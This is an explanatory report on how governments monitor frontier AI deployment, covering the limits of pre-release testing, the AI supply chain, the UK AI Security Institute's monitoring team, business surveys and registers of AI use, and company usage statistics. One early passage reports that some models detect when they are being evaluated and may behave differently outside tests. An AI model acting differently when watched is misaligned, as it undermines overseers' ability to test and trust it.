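# How governments monitor the deployment of frontier AI and assess its risks

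## What deployment monitoring is and which bodies do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the products that companies build on them. Deployment is the use of these systems for real tasks by the public, organisations or the company that made them. Deployment monitoring means continually collecting evidence on where people use AI systems, what they use them for, and what effects this has. Governments want this evidence mainly to assess risk, which means setting out, with reasons, what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and how sure the assessor is.

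Public bodies have so far put much of their effort into testing models before companies release them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does this for leading models, and a smaller centre in the US Department of Commerce does similar work. AISI also has a team whose stated task is to monitor deployment, which makes it the leading example of a government taking on both.

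### Why tests before release leave the risk open

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US centre, explains why the conditions testers choose differ from ordinary use. A model can respond differently to the same input, so any run of tests only samples its behaviour. Users send requests and follow-up questions that no tester wrote. Researchers have also found that some models detect when they are being evaluated, and these models may behave differently outside tests.

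A model's risks also depend on the tools it can use. A model with access to a browser and a bank account can make a payment, not just give bad advice about one. Software that uses such tools to carry out multi-step tasks is called an AI agent, and customers often attach the tools after the developer has finished testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on context, prompting, tools and the other software around them. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list how someone could misuse their systems.

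Harm also depends on the setting and the user. A wrong answer wastes some of a student's revision time, but a control room operator who acts on it could cut off a town's electricity.

The more a model is used, the more often its rare failures occur. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 100,000 requests of some kind. A test with 5,000 such requests would have roughly a 5% chance of finding one. An office that sends 1,000 a day would get a dangerous answer about every hundred days, while a service that handles 50 million a day would produce about 500 daily. A system's exposure is the number of people, organisations or decisions that depend on it, and testers cannot measure this before anyone uses the system. Rao and colleagues still consider early tests valuable, and want evidence from real use to inform their design.

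### One request along the supply chain

When a recruiter at a retail chain asks a CV-screening product to rank applicants, the recruiter is the user and the chain is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The product comes from an application provider, which adds its own instructions to the recruiter's request and passes the text to a model host, a company that runs the model on its servers. The host may have obtained the model from a developer, the company that trained it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes a real case in which Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model developed by Mistral, on its Azure servers for companies that build applications.

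Each party sees a different part of what happens:

- The recruiter sees the CVs and the ranking. The retail chain also knows whom it hired and who complained, but it has no view of other employers.
- The application provider sees requests from all its customers and knows that their purpose is recruitment. It has no automatic way of learning what became of the applicants.
- The model host processes the same text along with traffic from many other products, so it is well placed to count use by industry or region. Its customers expect confidentiality, however. Stein and colleagues note that hosts may still process the data anonymously for safety and commercial reasons.
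- A developer that leaves the hosting to others need not see any of the requests.

The rejected applicant bears the harm but may never learn that a model was involved. A government sees nothing unless one of these parties publishes something, reports it or answers a question.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so a single enquiry to OpenAI could cover most of the chain. By contrast, an open-weight model can have many hosts, because anyone can download its trained parameters. If a cloud company runs the model, or an application provider rents servers from one, a fairly large host still processes the requests. But Stein and colleagues point out that if thousands of organisations and individuals run the model on their own machines, the hosts are small and scattered, which makes it difficult to collect data at scale.

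### Three kinds of information, and why they belong together

Stein and colleagues sort the evidence into three kinds. The examples in the table below come from their paper's list of figures that governments could start requesting. An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it almost did.

| Kind of information | Best source | Examples | Drawbacks |
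|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model use | Usually model hosts | Number of users; volume of requests by industry and region; minutes of downtime a month | Coarse; may reveal market gaps to competitors |
| Application use | Usually application providers | Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy; degree of tool use; anonymised chat logs from users who consent | Privacy; users who know that they are sharing their logs make a biased sample |
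| Incidents and impacts | Usually outside observation | Declined requests and closed accounts; reports of harm and near misses | Companies may gain a reason to detect less misuse; the boundaries of an "AI incident" are hard to draw |

In CV screening, for example, each kind of information is of little use alone. A complaint from an applicant who suspects that her name counted against her is incident information, but the employer may see it as an isolated case. A host's figures might show that many large retailers buy products built on one model, but not that they use the model for hiring. Application providers' records would show that the model ranks applicants, but not whether it ranks them fairly.

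Together, the three would let an analyst see whether many employers are making the same mistake about the same people. Suppose each of five employers uses a screening tool that wrongly rejects one strong candidate in ten. If the tools err independently, the chance that all five reject the same strong candidate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five run on one model that makes identical judgements, the chance is one in ten. Real products would fall between the two, since each adds its own instructions and data. The error rate at any single employer is the same in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records.

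Stein and colleagues call their proposal "interconnected" monitoring because of this linking and because they want to tie each finding to a particular remedy. For example, a developer would fix a fault in a shared model, while a product's provider would fix a fault in that product's instructions. They base the proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration, which links a drug's effects across the population to individual doctors' observations, and can then add a warning label or take the drug off the market. Most of the evidence for the proposal comes from industries such as pharmaceuticals and transport, and it is mixed. For instance, accident investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. The paper gives no example of a government combining all three kinds of information for AI.

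### How this differs from a company watching its own system

Companies also monitor deployed AI, and the shared vocabulary causes confusion. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to divide this activity into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how well it serves its users, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has on people. Their scope is limited to a system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes adoption, the diffusion of models and broader economic trends. These are a large part of what a government needs to know.

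Companies and governments use information about downtime differently. When a model host's service fails, an engineer there tries to restore it within minutes, and who the customers are hardly matters for that task. A government analyst may receive the downtime figure months later as a monthly total, which becomes useful once she knows that, say, three hospital groups and an electricity company all relied on that host. The company has detailed data, gets it quickly and can intervene, but only for its own product. A public body has slower and coarser data but can compare companies and sectors. It also depends on the companies, since much of the data it would like to compare comes from their internal records.

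### The task of AISI's Societal Resilience Team

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, funded research on the societal risks of deployment before it described a team to work on them. It opened a grant programme on these risks in October 2024, and AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* distinguished them from the capabilities of individual models. In May 2025, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* listed "Societal Resilience" as one of six risk domains, covering risks that emerge as frontier systems spread and interact with economic and social structures.

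The fullest account of the team is AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, a post of July 2025. It gives the team the task of monitoring the deployment of frontier AI in different settings and providing the UK government with evidence-based risk assessments. The team began with four priority areas:

- **Critical overreliance.** Operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications networks could come to depend on AI for critical decisions, which opens the way to accidents and widespread failures.
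- **Emotional dependence.** AI companions and other systems with human-like features could leave users open to manipulation or unhealthy attachment, with young and vulnerable people most at risk.
- **Fraud and crime.** Criminals already use AI to make scams more convincing and to run them faster and in greater numbers.
- **Financial instability.** AI agents that make interconnected decisions in markets could increase volatility and contribute to a crash or a shortage of liquidity.

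AISI chose these areas by asking whether current or near-term systems could cause serious harm, and whether the team could feasibly monitor and mitigate that harm. The feasibility test is sensible for a new team, but it could exclude a grave risk that leaves few traces in data, so the list does not rank risks by severity. The team also monitors the labour market, the information people rely on, and the use of AI in education, healthcare and justice.

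The team's work has four steps. First, it maps how AI is actually used by sector, task and user group, including uses that an organisation has not approved and uses that developers did not anticipate. Second, it assesses which groups and systems are most at risk and how individual harms could cascade into a wider crisis. Third, it builds systems that use data collection, risk indicators and analysis to monitor risks as AI improves and spreads. Finally, it tests technical safeguards and policies to find out which work in practice. The team combines data scraping and experiments on how people use AI with threat modelling, which means working out how a harm could come about. A Challenge Fund pays outside researchers to study the same questions.

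It is less clear whether the team still exists in this form. AISI's job advert *Research Engineer*, which closed in June 2026, describes a "Societal Impacts" team that studies crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering. It does not list overreliance or financial instability. But AISI had already advertised for a Societal Impacts team with almost the same topics before the July 2025 post, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, so the later advert is weak evidence of a new name or narrower priorities. AISI still describes societal resilience as one of its research areas, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes societal resilience research. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 contains no announcement of a renaming or new priorities.

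AISI has continued the work. In 2026 it published an analysis of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, and the June advert mentions collecting public agent software and building datasets on exposure to risk. The July 2025 mandate probably still stands, but it is unclear from outside how AISI divides the work internally.

It is also hard to tell how much the UK spends on monitoring deployment. AISI reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff for all its work, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would invest a further £120 million. Neither sum shows how much goes to monitoring.

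### Other bodies that hold part of the task

AISI has no direct regulatory powers (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, 2026), so it relies heavily on public data and companies' cooperation. Some other bodies can compel answers, but each has a narrower or different purpose.

Statistics offices measure how widely AI is used. The US Census Bureau, for example, surveys businesses about their use of it. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics can require businesses to submit data under the Digital Economy Act 2017. It also receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for collecting regular data from AI companies. Sector regulators know their own industries in more depth. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, already monitors the availability of payment services. But a financial regulator is poorly placed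 to notice if hospitals depend on the same AI model as banks.

In the European Union, monitoring starts from legal duties in the AI Act. Article 72 covers monitoring by companies after a system reaches the market, and Article 73 covers reports of serious incidents. The evidence reaches more than one body because the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that other companies build on them.

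The nearest US counterpart to AISI was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published the monitoring report by Rao and colleagues in March 2026. By mid-October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This followed a September executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

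CAISI's core work is still evaluating models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of May 2026, reports more than 40 evaluations and describes agreements with developers that also allow assessment after release. Assessing a released model does not by itself show who uses it or for what.

The centre's independence and openness have changed more. Transformer reported that the administration stopped the centre from publishing model assessments in June. In August, Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) added in November that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of about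 $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

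## Surveys of organisations and public registers of AI use

Governments can find out which organisations use AI by asking them. A statistics office asks a sample of businesses the same question and uses the replies to estimate how common AI is across the economy. The estimate does not depend on what AI companies choose to disclose, and the office can repeat the survey for years. The main example is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks and has included questions on AI since September 2023.

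### How the Census Bureau arrives at a percentage

The U.S. Census Bureau selects businesses for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey from a list based on its own register of employers. The list excludes farms, railways, the postal service, investment funds and public administration, among others (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026), so the survey cannot show how government departments use AI.

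Each year the Bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from the frame, taking the same percentage from each sector in each state. It divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the questions about once every 12 weeks.

A survey without such a frame can produce a very different number. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners, all alumni of the bank's entrepreneurship programme. In the Census Bureau's survey, fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees reported using AI in spring 2026. The two surveys also differ in other ways, but owners who join such a programme are probably keener than most to try new tools.

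Businesses do not have to answer the Bureau's questions, and most do not. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports an average response rate of about 16% in the first months of the AI questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of around 10%, or some 117,000 businesses, for a longer set of AI questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026.

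The Bureau uses weights to make the businesses that reply stand for those that do not:

final weight = sampling weight × state factor × sector factor

The sampling weight is the number of businesses that each selected business represents. To get the state factor, the Bureau divides the total weight of all the businesses it selected in a state and size class by the total weight of those that replied. If one in ten replied, the factor is ten. The sector factor then makes the same kind of correction for each sector and size class. The published rate is the total final weight of the businesses that answered yes, divided by the total final weight of all that answered the question. The latter includes businesses that ticked "do not know", about one in ten. Leaving them out would raise a rate of 18% to about 20%.

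This correction works only if the businesses that reply resemble those of the same type that do not. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 of 1,000 similar firms use AI. If 30 of those 200 reply and 70 of the other 800 do, the response rate is 10% and the survey estimate of AI use is 30%, although the true figure is 20%. Weighting cannot correct this, because all 100 firms that replied have the same weight. The bias could equally be downward. The size classes are also coarse. The top class starts at 20 employees, so the weights would not correct for firms with 5,000 staff replying less often than firms with 30.

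The margin of error covers a separate problem, chance variation in who is sampled. The Bureau splits its respondents into ten groups, recalculates the estimate ten times, leaving out a different group each time, and derives a standard error from how much the results vary. The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For an estimate of 50% with a standard error of half a percentage point, the interval runs from 49.2% to 50.8%.

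Estimates for single sectors are much less precise. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, puts their standard errors at about 1 to 3 percentage points. If the standard error is 2 points in each of two rounds, a change has to exceed about 4.7 points to be distinguishable from chance. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May, with no significant change since December. A real rise of three or four points could easily have gone undetected. The sector figures also exclude any business that operates in more than one sector, which the Bureau counts only in the national total, so a group that combines a bank with a software company would be missing from the finance figure.

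### How much of the rise comes from a new question

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in September 2025. The Bureau chose the narrow phrase to capture significant use, so a furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", which would count the furniture maker's advertisements. In the first results under the new wording, 17.3% of businesses said yes.

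The rate had therefore risen by 7.3 points in about two months. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculates that the old series had risen by 3.9 points in the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace, real growth would explain about 0.7 of the 7.3 points, and the new wording would explain the other 6.6, or about nine-tenths of the increase.

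This estimate is rough because it compares responses from before and after the wording changed, with a gap from 1 October to 13 November, when the federal shutdown stopped data collection. The cleanest test would be to give each wording to a random half of the same panel. Analysts also cannot convert old figures into new ones with a single multiplier. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing when the question changed, but by only 47% in professional services.

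The new series has kept rising. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) gives 22% for the end of July 2026, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October. The latter figure is about 21 points higher than the original 3.7% of three years earlier, but roughly a third of that rise comes from the change of question.

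Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the old series that the share of US workers using AI at work, adjusted for firm size, had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. Its data came from the weeks before the shutdown, which delayed the Bureau's release by six weeks to 20 November 2025. The later growth suggests that the fall was either brief or noise.

Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that September's executive order on the term "super intelligence" has affected the Bureau too. If the order changed the wording of the question that businesses see, there would be a second break in the series, and comparisons over time would become harder again.

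### The UK figures

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) also runs a voluntary survey of businesses every two weeks. Businesses choose from a list of technologies, such as large language models and image processing, and using any one of them counts as using AI. ONS's *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) reports that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in September 2023. The share was 49% among businesses with at least 250 employees and 28% among those with fewer than ten. An earlier release, ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), reports 25% for late December 2025, but that figure covers businesses of all sizes, so it is not directly comparable with the 35%.

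The response rate in June was 26.7%, well above the US rate, and 38,637 businesses replied. The bigger weakness for risk assessment is that the ONS survey excludes energy generation and supply, finance and insurance, public administration, and publicly provided health and education. It therefore does not cover energy grids, which AISI worries could come to depend on AI.

Surveys that used comparable questions in both countries found more AI use in the US than in the UK. ONS cites one in which 43% of US workers and around 36% of UK workers reported using AI in their jobs, and another in which executives reported use at 78% of US firms and 71% of UK firms. The two offices' own figures show higher use among UK businesses, probably because their questions differ and the UK headline figure leaves out the smallest firms.

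### Counting firms and counting workers

A survey can produce two very different rates of AI use from accurate answers to the same question, depending on whether it counts every firm equally or weights firms by their number of staff. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 staff each, of which 20% use AI, and 10 firms with 500 staff each, of which 60% do. Then 24% of firms use AI, but those firms employ about 54% of all staff.

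| | Firms | Firms using AI | All workers | Workers at firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 90 | 18 | 900 | 180 |
| Large firms | 10 | 6 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 5,900 | 3,180 |

Of the firms, 24% use AI, and they employ 54% of the workers. An official who is planning advice for small businesses needs the 24% figure, while one estimating how many people work at firms that a faulty model could disrupt needs the 54%. Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI themselves, which would be 18% if a third of the staff at each of those firms used it.

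Employment in the real US economy is even more concentrated in large firms. Allen shows that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but provide 56.2% of employment. These firms are also the most likely to use AI.

### Why employers and workers give different answers

Around the end of 2025, three US surveys produced four quite different rates:

| Survey | Who answers | What the percentage counts | Result |
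|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, by firm | Someone at the business | Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, by employment | Someone at the business | Workers employed at those firms | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers employed at firms that use any AI | 78% |

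Allen attributes much of the gap to firm size, because the executives' survey weights each firm by its number of employees, while the Bureau's headline rate counts every firm equally. Size seems to explain less than he expected. After his note appeared, the Bureau published an employment-weighted rate of 32%, compared with its headline rate of 18%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap.

Some of the rest is probably due to who fills in the form. When the Bureau tested its questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know their company's technical plans. Executives have a better overview, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to present their firm as a user of AI. People who have answered the Bureau's survey before may still assume that it asks only about substantial use.

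Some AI use goes unreported because respondents don't know about it. A company may buy accounting software without ever learning that it contains AI. Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) makes the same point about workers, who may say they don't use AI while using a program that contains it. This lowers the figures in surveys of both companies and workers.

Employees also use AI without their employer's involvement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms used it in a business function. At least 5% of firms therefore had staff who used AI but did not report using it in a business function. Firms answered the survey, so these figures include only the use that the person replying knew about. In the UK, 55% of employed people told ONS that they use AI for work or education,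 compared with the 35% of businesses that reported using it. Part of that difference comes from education and from large employers, so it does not measure use that employers don't know about either.

It is harder to establish how much of this use is unapproved. Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 which found that a fair amount took place without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. He doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report such high rates of adoption. That is reasonable as far as the adoption rate goes, but a high rate of official use is weak evidence that unapproved use has faded. An executive can truthfully report that the company uses AI while its staff paste customer records into a different chatbot that nobody has approved.

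In small firms, it may be unclear what counts as unapproved use. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% of owners whose business used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation in which 19% of small-business workers said employees exploring on their own had mostly driven adoption, and 11% said the organisation had. To measure unapproved use, a government would have to ask workers anonymously which AI tools they use and whether their employer provides or permits them.

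### What a "yes" leaves out

If a survey asks only whether an organisation uses AI, a hospital that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot and a hospital that uses AI to decide which scans a doctor reads first would both answer yes. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) acknowledges that its headline measure treats all reported uses as equivalent. In June 2026 it added a question about the extent of use, and only 10% of the businesses that used AI described their use as extensive. Larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure, which is a problem for risk assessment because failures at these businesses could affect the most people.

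Evidence from the United States also suggests that most firms using AI make limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Tran adds that about half of the businesses using AI appeared not to use it for any of the tasks the Bureau listed. He also points out that the Bureau's definition includes machine learning and voice recognition, which have been common for a decade or more. The rate could therefore rise without any increase in the use of frontier AI.

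The headline questions also do not identify which model a business uses, so they cannot show how many businesses use the same one. Payment records provide some of this information. Inc. Russia reports figures from Ramp, a US company that tracks the payments of more than 85,000 businesses. In October 2026, 56.8% of these businesses paid for AI services, and slightly more used models from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Median spending on AI was about $16 per employee a month, while in the top 1% of firms it was about $10,200. However, Ramp's customers are not typical of US businesses, and the records omit free tools and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves.

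To estimate how much businesses depend on AI, a survey would have to ask which model they use and through which supplier, which decisions rely on it, and what staff would do if it stopped working for a day. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ask financial firms in more detail than a general survey can. Statistics that AI companies compile from chat logs help show what people use AI for, but not what would happen without it.

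### Registers of named systems

Statistics offices protect the identity of the businesses that answer their surveys, so a regulator who learns that a third of financial firms use AI cannot look up which ones. Public registers provide some of this information, since each entry names a system and the organisation responsible for it.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, argue that governments should keep registers of frontier models, as they already do for medicines, chemicals and nuclear materials. They judged the registers that existed in 2024 too limited to provide the oversight governments have in other industries. Under their proposal, developers would have to register each model before deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, the computing power used to train it, the results of safety tests, its functions,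 and how the developer monitors it after release. Companies that use frontier models would have to check that the model is registered, which gives developers a commercial reason to comply. Such a register would help a government find the developer of a faulty model, but finding the hospitals that use it would take further work, because the entries mostly describe the model and its developer.

Government registers of AI use differ mainly in whose systems they cover. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers public bodies' own tools if they deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect it. The body records what the tool is for, how it works, what data it uses, how staff oversee it and what the risks are. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33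 published records in January 2025, so a tool's absence from the register was no evidence that departments were not using it.

US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, listing each use's purpose and stage of development. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined these inventories in December 2023. Twenty agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of them had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses. Some of that increase may reflect better reporting, so the count is a poor measure of growth in AI use. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish their inventories.

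The European Union's database will include AI systems from the private sector. Under the AI Act, companies that supply most kinds of high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, will have to register the system and its intended purpose. Public authorities will also have to register their use of such systems, but private employers and banks generally will not. Exceptions include systems for policing and migration, which will go into a section closed to the public, and systems for critical infrastructure, which will go into national registers instead. The duty to register has not yet taken effect, so there is no meaningful number of entries to report.

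China requires companies to pass a security assessment and then file any generative AI service that they offer to the public and that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes each service's name, company and filing number, and it counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024. A model that a power company uses only internally does not need to be filed. Applications built on a model that another company has already filed go through a simpler local registration, and they must display that model's name and filing number. Outsiders can therefore trace a public application to its underlying model, which the UK and US surveys do not allow. The published list does not show how many people use the application or the model.

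## Usage records held by AI companies

Surveys and registers show which organisations use AI, but give little detail about what people ask it to do. The companies that run the models have that detail because every request passes through their servers. Usage data means records of these requests, or statistics drawn from them. Governments usually see only percentages that a company has calculated from the records, and these depend heavily on the company's method.

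### From a private conversation to a percentage

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a detailed account of its method in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that uses Claude itself to sort conversations, so that staff do not have to read them. Suppose a hospital ward manager pastes in a staff rota, complete with her colleagues' names, and asks Claude to share out the Christmas shifts fairly. If she uses a personal account, her conversation could go through these steps:

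1. Anthropic takes a random sample. For its general picture of use it took 1 million conversations from 17 to 24 October 2024, and each counted once. For a comparison of languages it sampled Claude's replies instead and then kept one per conversation, so a conversation with 20 replies had up to 20 times the chance of selection of a conversation with one.
2. A small Claude model reads the conversation and summarises what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns. The result might be "The user wants help allocating holiday shifts among staff".
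3. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A method called k-means then sorts them into groups. It picks a set number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Clio can produce thousands of groups.
4. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The limit on accounts matters because one manager might have 300 conversations about the same rota.
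5. A model reads some of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title, such as "Plan staff rotas and shift patterns", and a short description. Another check by a model removes groups whose description still contains private information. Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings.

An analyst would see the title, the description and the size of the group, but not the rota. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the process costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so expense is a weak reason for a company not to produce regular statistics.

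Anthropic's later studies match conversations to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, to compare AI use with employment figures. The catalogue is too long to give a model all at once. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), an AISI study, therefore uses Anthropic's method, in which a model picks one of 12 broad areas, then one of about 400 narrower groups, and finally one of 18,796 tasks. Standard tables link each task to an occupation.

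The resulting figures describe tasks and can be a poor guide to who the users are. The ward manager's request, for example, might count as office work. When Anthropic surveyed Claude users in 2026, 23% of them were managers, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. An official who took the 4% as the share of users who manage people would greatly underestimate that share.

### What the company studies found

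Anthropic publishes its results in a series called the Economic Index. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February. The sample covered Claude.ai (its consumer website) and its API (which other software uses to send requests to Claude). Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. Over three months, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to programming work moving to the API and partly to an influx of more casual users.

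The March edition also reports that 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks performed with Claude. This figure accumulates over successive samples and counts the kinds of task that have appeared in them, so it does not show that half of all occupations depend on Claude.

The June edition replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample taken then would have made tax advice look much more common than it is. The new method should give steadier figures, but it makes comparisons with earlier editions less reliable.

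Anthropic also linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their survey answers, sampling up to 20 sessions from each person. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People in computer and mathematical jobs made up roughly 30% of the sample, compared with 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women, so the answers describe frequent users of Claude and not workers in general. Linking the records to a survey is still valuable for risk assessment, because researchers can learn what job someone does and whether they could manage without the answer, as well as what they asked for.

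The most common uses of AI may not be the most important ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes Anthropic's November 2026 study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

In September 2025, OpenAI published a study of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Over that period, the share of messages unrelated to work grew from about half to more than 70%. Most people wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing, and only about 4% of messages concerned programming.

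### Why platforms give such different figures

Stein compares several companies' figures by converting them to the same occupational groups. Bing Copilot is Microsoft's search assistant, Comet is an AI agent that works in a browser, and OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process.

| Platform | Period | What the share counts | Computer and mathematical | Office and administrative | Education |
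|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | Jan–Sep 2024 | Conversations | 6.5% | 13.1% | 5.6% |
| Comet | Jul–Oct 2025 | Queries | 30.4% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude.ai | Nov 2025 | Conversations | 36.0% | 8.3% | 16.2% |
| ChatGPT | May 2024–Jun 2025 | Approximated from a chart | 36.6% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| Claude API | Nov 2025 | API use | 51.7% | 15.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenRouter | May–Nov 2025 | Tokens | 58.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

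Computer and mathematical occupations employ only 1.8% of the world's workers, so all six platforms over-represent them. But the share of use devoted to computing ranges from 6.5% to 58% across the platforms, so no single platform's figure is a reliable estimate for AI use overall.

The two Claude rows are the easiest to compare because they cover the same company and month. Computing work is nearly 16 points higher on the API, partly because people who send requests through an API are mostly building or running software. The counting method also adds to the difference. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many smaller requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. A programmer who fixes one fault could therefore be counted many times, while the ward manager is counted once.

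Counting tokens instead of requests makes programming's share look even larger. Suppose 20 of a platform's 100 requests are for programming and use 10,000 tokens each, while the other 80 use 1,000 each. Programming makes up 20% of requests but 71% of tokens. Real differences can be about this large. Anthropic found that work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median, and that a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Tokens are a sensible unit for estimating electricity use or cost, but they are close to useless for estimating how many people could receive bad medical advice.

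The method of classification also affects the results. Microsoft's researchers matched conversations to general work activities, such as gathering information, that each belong to many occupations. This spreads use more evenly across occupations and probably explains part of Bing Copilot's low figure for computing. On OpenRouter, role-play made up 17% of tokens, and Stein had to place it in the nearest occupational group, arts, design and entertainment, which makes OpenRouter look popular with designers.

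Finally, the datasets cover different periods, and usage changes quickly. Anthropic reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API. The Bing Copilot data ends almost a year before that period begins.

The ChatGPT row needs particular caution because Stein's 36.6% is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that about 4% of messages concern programming. Computer and mathematical work is a broader category than programming, but probably not nine times as broad. The chart that Stein used may have covered only some messages, or sorted them by the user's job. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the apparent similarity between the ChatGPT and Claude.ai figures is weak evidence that people use the two in the same way.

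Companies tend to publish usage as percentages, but a government that wants to estimate harm needs the number of requests, because even an accurate percentage cannot show exposure without a total. Suppose that questions about medicines fall from 5% of requests to 4% while a service grows from 100 million requests a month to 200 million. The number of questions about medicines still rises from 5 million a month to 8 million.

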